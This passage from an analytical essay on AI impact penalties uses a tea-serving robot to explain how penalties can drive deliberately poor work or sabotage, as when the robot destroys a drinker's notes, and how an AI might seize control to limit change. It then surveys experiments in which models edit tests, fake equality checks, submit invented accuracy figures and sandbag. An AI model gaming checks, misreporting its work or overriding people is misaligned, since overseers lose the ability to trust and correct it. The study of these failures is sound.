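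An impact penalty may lead the agent to serve gravy, because a disappointing substitute changes less. Suppose the person leaves the gravy untouched and stays glum. Gravy and excellent tea both earn the full point, but gravy scores 1 − 2λ after the penalty and excellent tea scores 1 − 8λ, so any penalty makes gravy the higher-scoring choice.

The tasteless tea also depends partly on the task score, which gives too little credit for flavour. This flaw allows the agent to score well with bad tea, but the agent only has a reason to make it because of the penalty. With the Lego blocks, the flawed task score was enough by itself, because exploiting it took less work than doing the intended task.

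The harm in the tea case is small because the penalty pulls the person's satisfaction towards the baseline, so they lose only the benefit of the tea. The loss falls on the person who asked because the task was meant to change their state more than anyone else's. A penalty can also cause much worse failures, such as an AI killing people to offset the lives saved by its cancer cure.

Strengthening the safeguard causes the harm here, since raising λ from 0.05 to 0.1 turns excellent tea into tasteless tea. A designer could easily make this mistake, because strengthening safeguards is a natural reaction when a robot misbehaves. If the designer monitored only deliveries and total impact, they would see a completed task and a lower impact, and might conclude that the stricter setting had worked.

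### Changes that the penalty misses

"Loophole" is a slightly misleading word for the tasteless tea, because the robot does just what the penalty rewards. The penalty is weighted too heavily here, though many people who worry about impact measures worry mostly that the penalty will be too light.

If the plan that scores highest without a penalty is harmful, the best plan with the penalty may be a close variant that keeps the full task reward and does the same harm in a way the penalty's measure doesn't register. A more capable agent considers more plans, so it is more likely to find such a variant, and the designer can't check the measure against plans that nobody has thought of. Krakovna and colleagues make a similar point about rewards in general. If the specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, while a poorer one misses it and behaves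 more as the designer hoped.

Some of these gaps are hard to see in advance. Suppose two AIs are each ordered to drain a lake, and each would do the whole job if the other did nothing. Each compares the dry lake with what would have happened without its own involvement. The lake would have been dry then too, so neither measures any impact. Another proposed penalty was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero in some conceivable worlds. The penalty in those worlds would be so large that the agent would devote all its effort to making them even less likely than they already were.

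One reply is that a low-impact agent has little to gain from a loophole. If the task reward has a maximum and an ordinary plan nearly reaches it, a loophole can save the agent little more than the penalty on the ordinary plan. For excellent tea at λ = 0.05, that penalty is 0.4 points, so the loophole isn't worthwhile if finding and using it causes more than 8 units of measured change. This seems a reasonable defence against elaborate schemes, but not against a trick that causes little measured change, because a maximiser takes any gain, however small.

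Measuring more things would close some of the gaps, but it could also make the tea worse, since a longer list is more likely to include the drinker's good mood.

### Taking control in order to change less

Yudkowsky's more alarming objection to penalties that cover the whole world is that having to keep the world close to a baseline gives an agent a use for a great deal of power. He imagines an AI that only answers questions. Its answer of "yes" makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Florida is in ruins in the baseline, so the AI escapes from its computer and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

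The usual reply is that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most one point and the AI loses λ points for each unit of change, it never knowingly causes more than 1/λ units of change. Taking over the world would presumably cause far more than that, so the AI would stay silent if answering meant it would then have to take control.

This reply is sound when the AI chooses its whole plan in advance and predicts the results correctly, but it can fail after a surprise. Suppose a tea robot with an inaction baseline and λ = 0.1 serves a cup that it expects to cause 2 units of change. The caffeine keeps the drinker awake, and the robot realises that they are about to make a discovery that will bring the total to 1,000 units. Doing nothing would now lose the robot 100 points, while destroying the drinker's notes to hold the total to 20 units would lose it only 2. The one-point limit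 on the task doesn't prevent the sabotage, because the robot gains 98 points by reducing a penalty that has no limit.

The reply is stronger with the stepwise inaction baseline. The discovery has become part of what will happen by default, so destroying the notes would count as a new change, and doing nothing adds no penalty. However, this baseline also gives the robot no reason to close a door it has left open. With a starting-state baseline, the reply fails from the start, because even inaction brings a penalty whenever the world changes by itself.

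Another reply is that a penalty based on the AI's own predictions would ignore the sneeze, because the AI can't tell whether a sneeze makes a hurricane more or less likely to hit Florida. This deals with most chaotic effects, but the objection still holds if the AI can foresee even one large effect. For example, its answer might amount to a proof of a theorem that predictably leads to a new source of energy. Giving no answer would have consequences too, since the researchers would probably build a different AI.

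The designer can deal with silence by defining the baseline as the world in which a random event replaces the AI's answer with a blank, so that a blank answer has no impact by definition. The AI then always has an option with zero penalty, but that option may not be good for anyone.

A designer could also seal the AI in a box, penalise only changes outside the box during the next hour, and destroy everything inside except a short answer before anyone reads it. Yudkowsky asked whether the impact measure adds anything to this scheme, given the short deadline, the short answer and the destroyed computer. The measure could still discourage the AI from breaking out within the hour. But the scheme doesn't suit a robot that serves tea, because the robot can't do that from inside a sealed box.

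Attainable utility preservation addresses the objection more directly because it counts an increase in the agent's own abilities as change. The agent would therefore incur a large penalty for gaining enough power to keep the world from changing.

### What current models do with their objectives

Recent experiments give good evidence that AI models exploit the literal wording of their objectives, at least when a program or a stated rule scores their work. In *ImpossibleBench*, which has the cleanest design, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. They also told the models to follow the instructions when the two conflicted. On tasks based on real software repairs, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered test result and 54% of those with two contradictory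 tests. On shorter programming problems with one altered result, it passed only 2.9%.

Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any faulty test reduced its cheating to 1%, compared with 92% under a looser prompt. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, giving it a way to hand the problem back to a person reduced its cheating from 54% to 9%.

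Models also take shortcuts when an honest solution exists. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as searching logs and training a small statistical model. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero worked out that the checker never opened the trained model, so it submitted an empty file with invented accuracy figures. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models when the honest work became harder and the shortcuts stayed the same, although the increases for the two Claude models were too small to be reliable individually. Better-protected tests cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and barely affected how often models succeeded.

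Models also game specifications outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models in eight settings, five of which had nothing to do with code. Every model gamed the specification in most of the eight. The setting closest to the tea case is a customer service job in which the model should send every customer a link for rating its performance. A model that games this job sends the link to friendly customers more often than to angry ones, which raises its ratings without making anyone more satisfied.

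Gaming has also begun to interfere with the measurement of what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. From the results, METR estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating:

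| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The middle interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

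These results are evidence that models game task scores, but not that they fail the way the tea robot does. The researchers didn't penalise the models for changing their surroundings, so the models had no penalty to reduce by doing a task badly. The results do support one premise of the tea argument, that capable systems find gaps between a score and its purpose. But Thaman suggests that models turn to exploits when these are simpler than honest work, whereas the tea robot would spoil the tea even if good tea were just as easy to make.

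### Hidden ability and excessive caution

A system that makes poor tea on purpose may seem to be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. A model might sandbag to seem less dangerous, or to prevent its developer from retraining it. Its behaviour then depends on whether it thinks someone is testing it and on what a good result would lead to. The tea robot in the basic model serves the same cup whether or not anyone is testing it, and improves only if the designer changes the score. The robot with an attainable-utility penalty is an exception. It hid its ability by making ordinary tea, because impressing its owner could have led to extra duties, which would have counted as change.

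A disappointing result is easier to diagnose when it comes from an unwise penalty than when the model is hiding its ability, because the penalty is visible in the design and hidden ability leaves testers little evidence. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI could also catch worse tendencies. METR might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

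Excessive caution is also a different problem. A chatbot that refuses a harmless request has usually treated it as risky, so evidence that the request is safe should help. The tea robot's penalty counts harmless changes too, so evidence that tea is harmless would not change its behaviour. In the tea model, the equivalent of a refusal is making no tea, which happens only when λ is above 1/4. After a refusal, the person knows to make their own tea, but they may mistake a tasteless cup for an honest attempt.

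A vague or diluted answer from a chatbot looks more like the tasteless tea. It could come from caution, lack of ability, a tendency to save effort, or sandbagging. An impact penalty seems the least likely explanation, since there is little public evidence that developers use one.

### Whether trained agents want their reward

The calculations for the tea robot assume an agent that chooses the plan with the highest score. That describes a planning program with the score written into it, but it may not describe an agent trained by reward. In training, reward changes the agent so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. On one view, reward does only this, acting like a setting for how much to learn from each experience, and the trained agent need not want reward or even represent it. One of the researchers who developed attainable utility preservation later adopted this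 view and called it a misconception that reward functions specify goals.

If this view is right, the more dramatic arguments are much weaker, because they depend on an agent that works towards the score in situations it has never met. A trained robot might only have habits, such as steeping the tea for four minutes and walking around vases. It would not search for changes that the penalty misses, and it would have no reason to take over the world to keep its penalty low.

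The tasteless tea requires much less. At λ = 0.1, a tasteless cup scores higher than an excellent one. If the robot varies the brewing time during training, shorter brews will earn more reward and so become more common, regardless of the robot's goals. This kind of trial and error was enough to lead the SafeLife agents to destroy yellow cells to reduce a penalty. But a robot that started with good habits and never tried a short brew could keep making good tea, because training can't reinforce something that never happens.

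Evidence from current models is mixed on whether this behaviour is habit or planning. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 hard programming tasks with every trace of the answer removed. Nearly all of them still searched for it; Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception. Gui interprets this as a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked their answers, which fits the idea of habit. But the models couldn't know in advance that the search would fail, and one reasoned explicitly that it was probably in a benchmark whose files might contain the fix, which looks more like planning.

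Two of the settings from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues bear more directly on the question. In one, the model learns that the grader will probably give the most points for a particular wrong answer. In the other, it chooses between a bad action with a high reward and a good action without one. Models often gave the wrong answer in the first setting, so a stated score can influence them even when it is unrelated to the truth. They may have been seeking points, or they may have learned in training to follow hints about what a grader wants. The researchers also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and the trained versions gamed specifications 32% to 170% more often. This suggests that such training encourages gaming, but it doesn't show whether the models want reward.

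People can also give a language model an objective in words, whatever its training rewarded. In *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) found that GPT-4's Twitter posts became more toxic as it revised them over several rounds to make them more engaging, without any further training. Telling it to avoid toxic posts didn't prevent this. Asking a model to keep revising its work to have less effect on the world might similarly produce results closer and closer to tasteless tea, but Pan's experiments didn't test that instruction.
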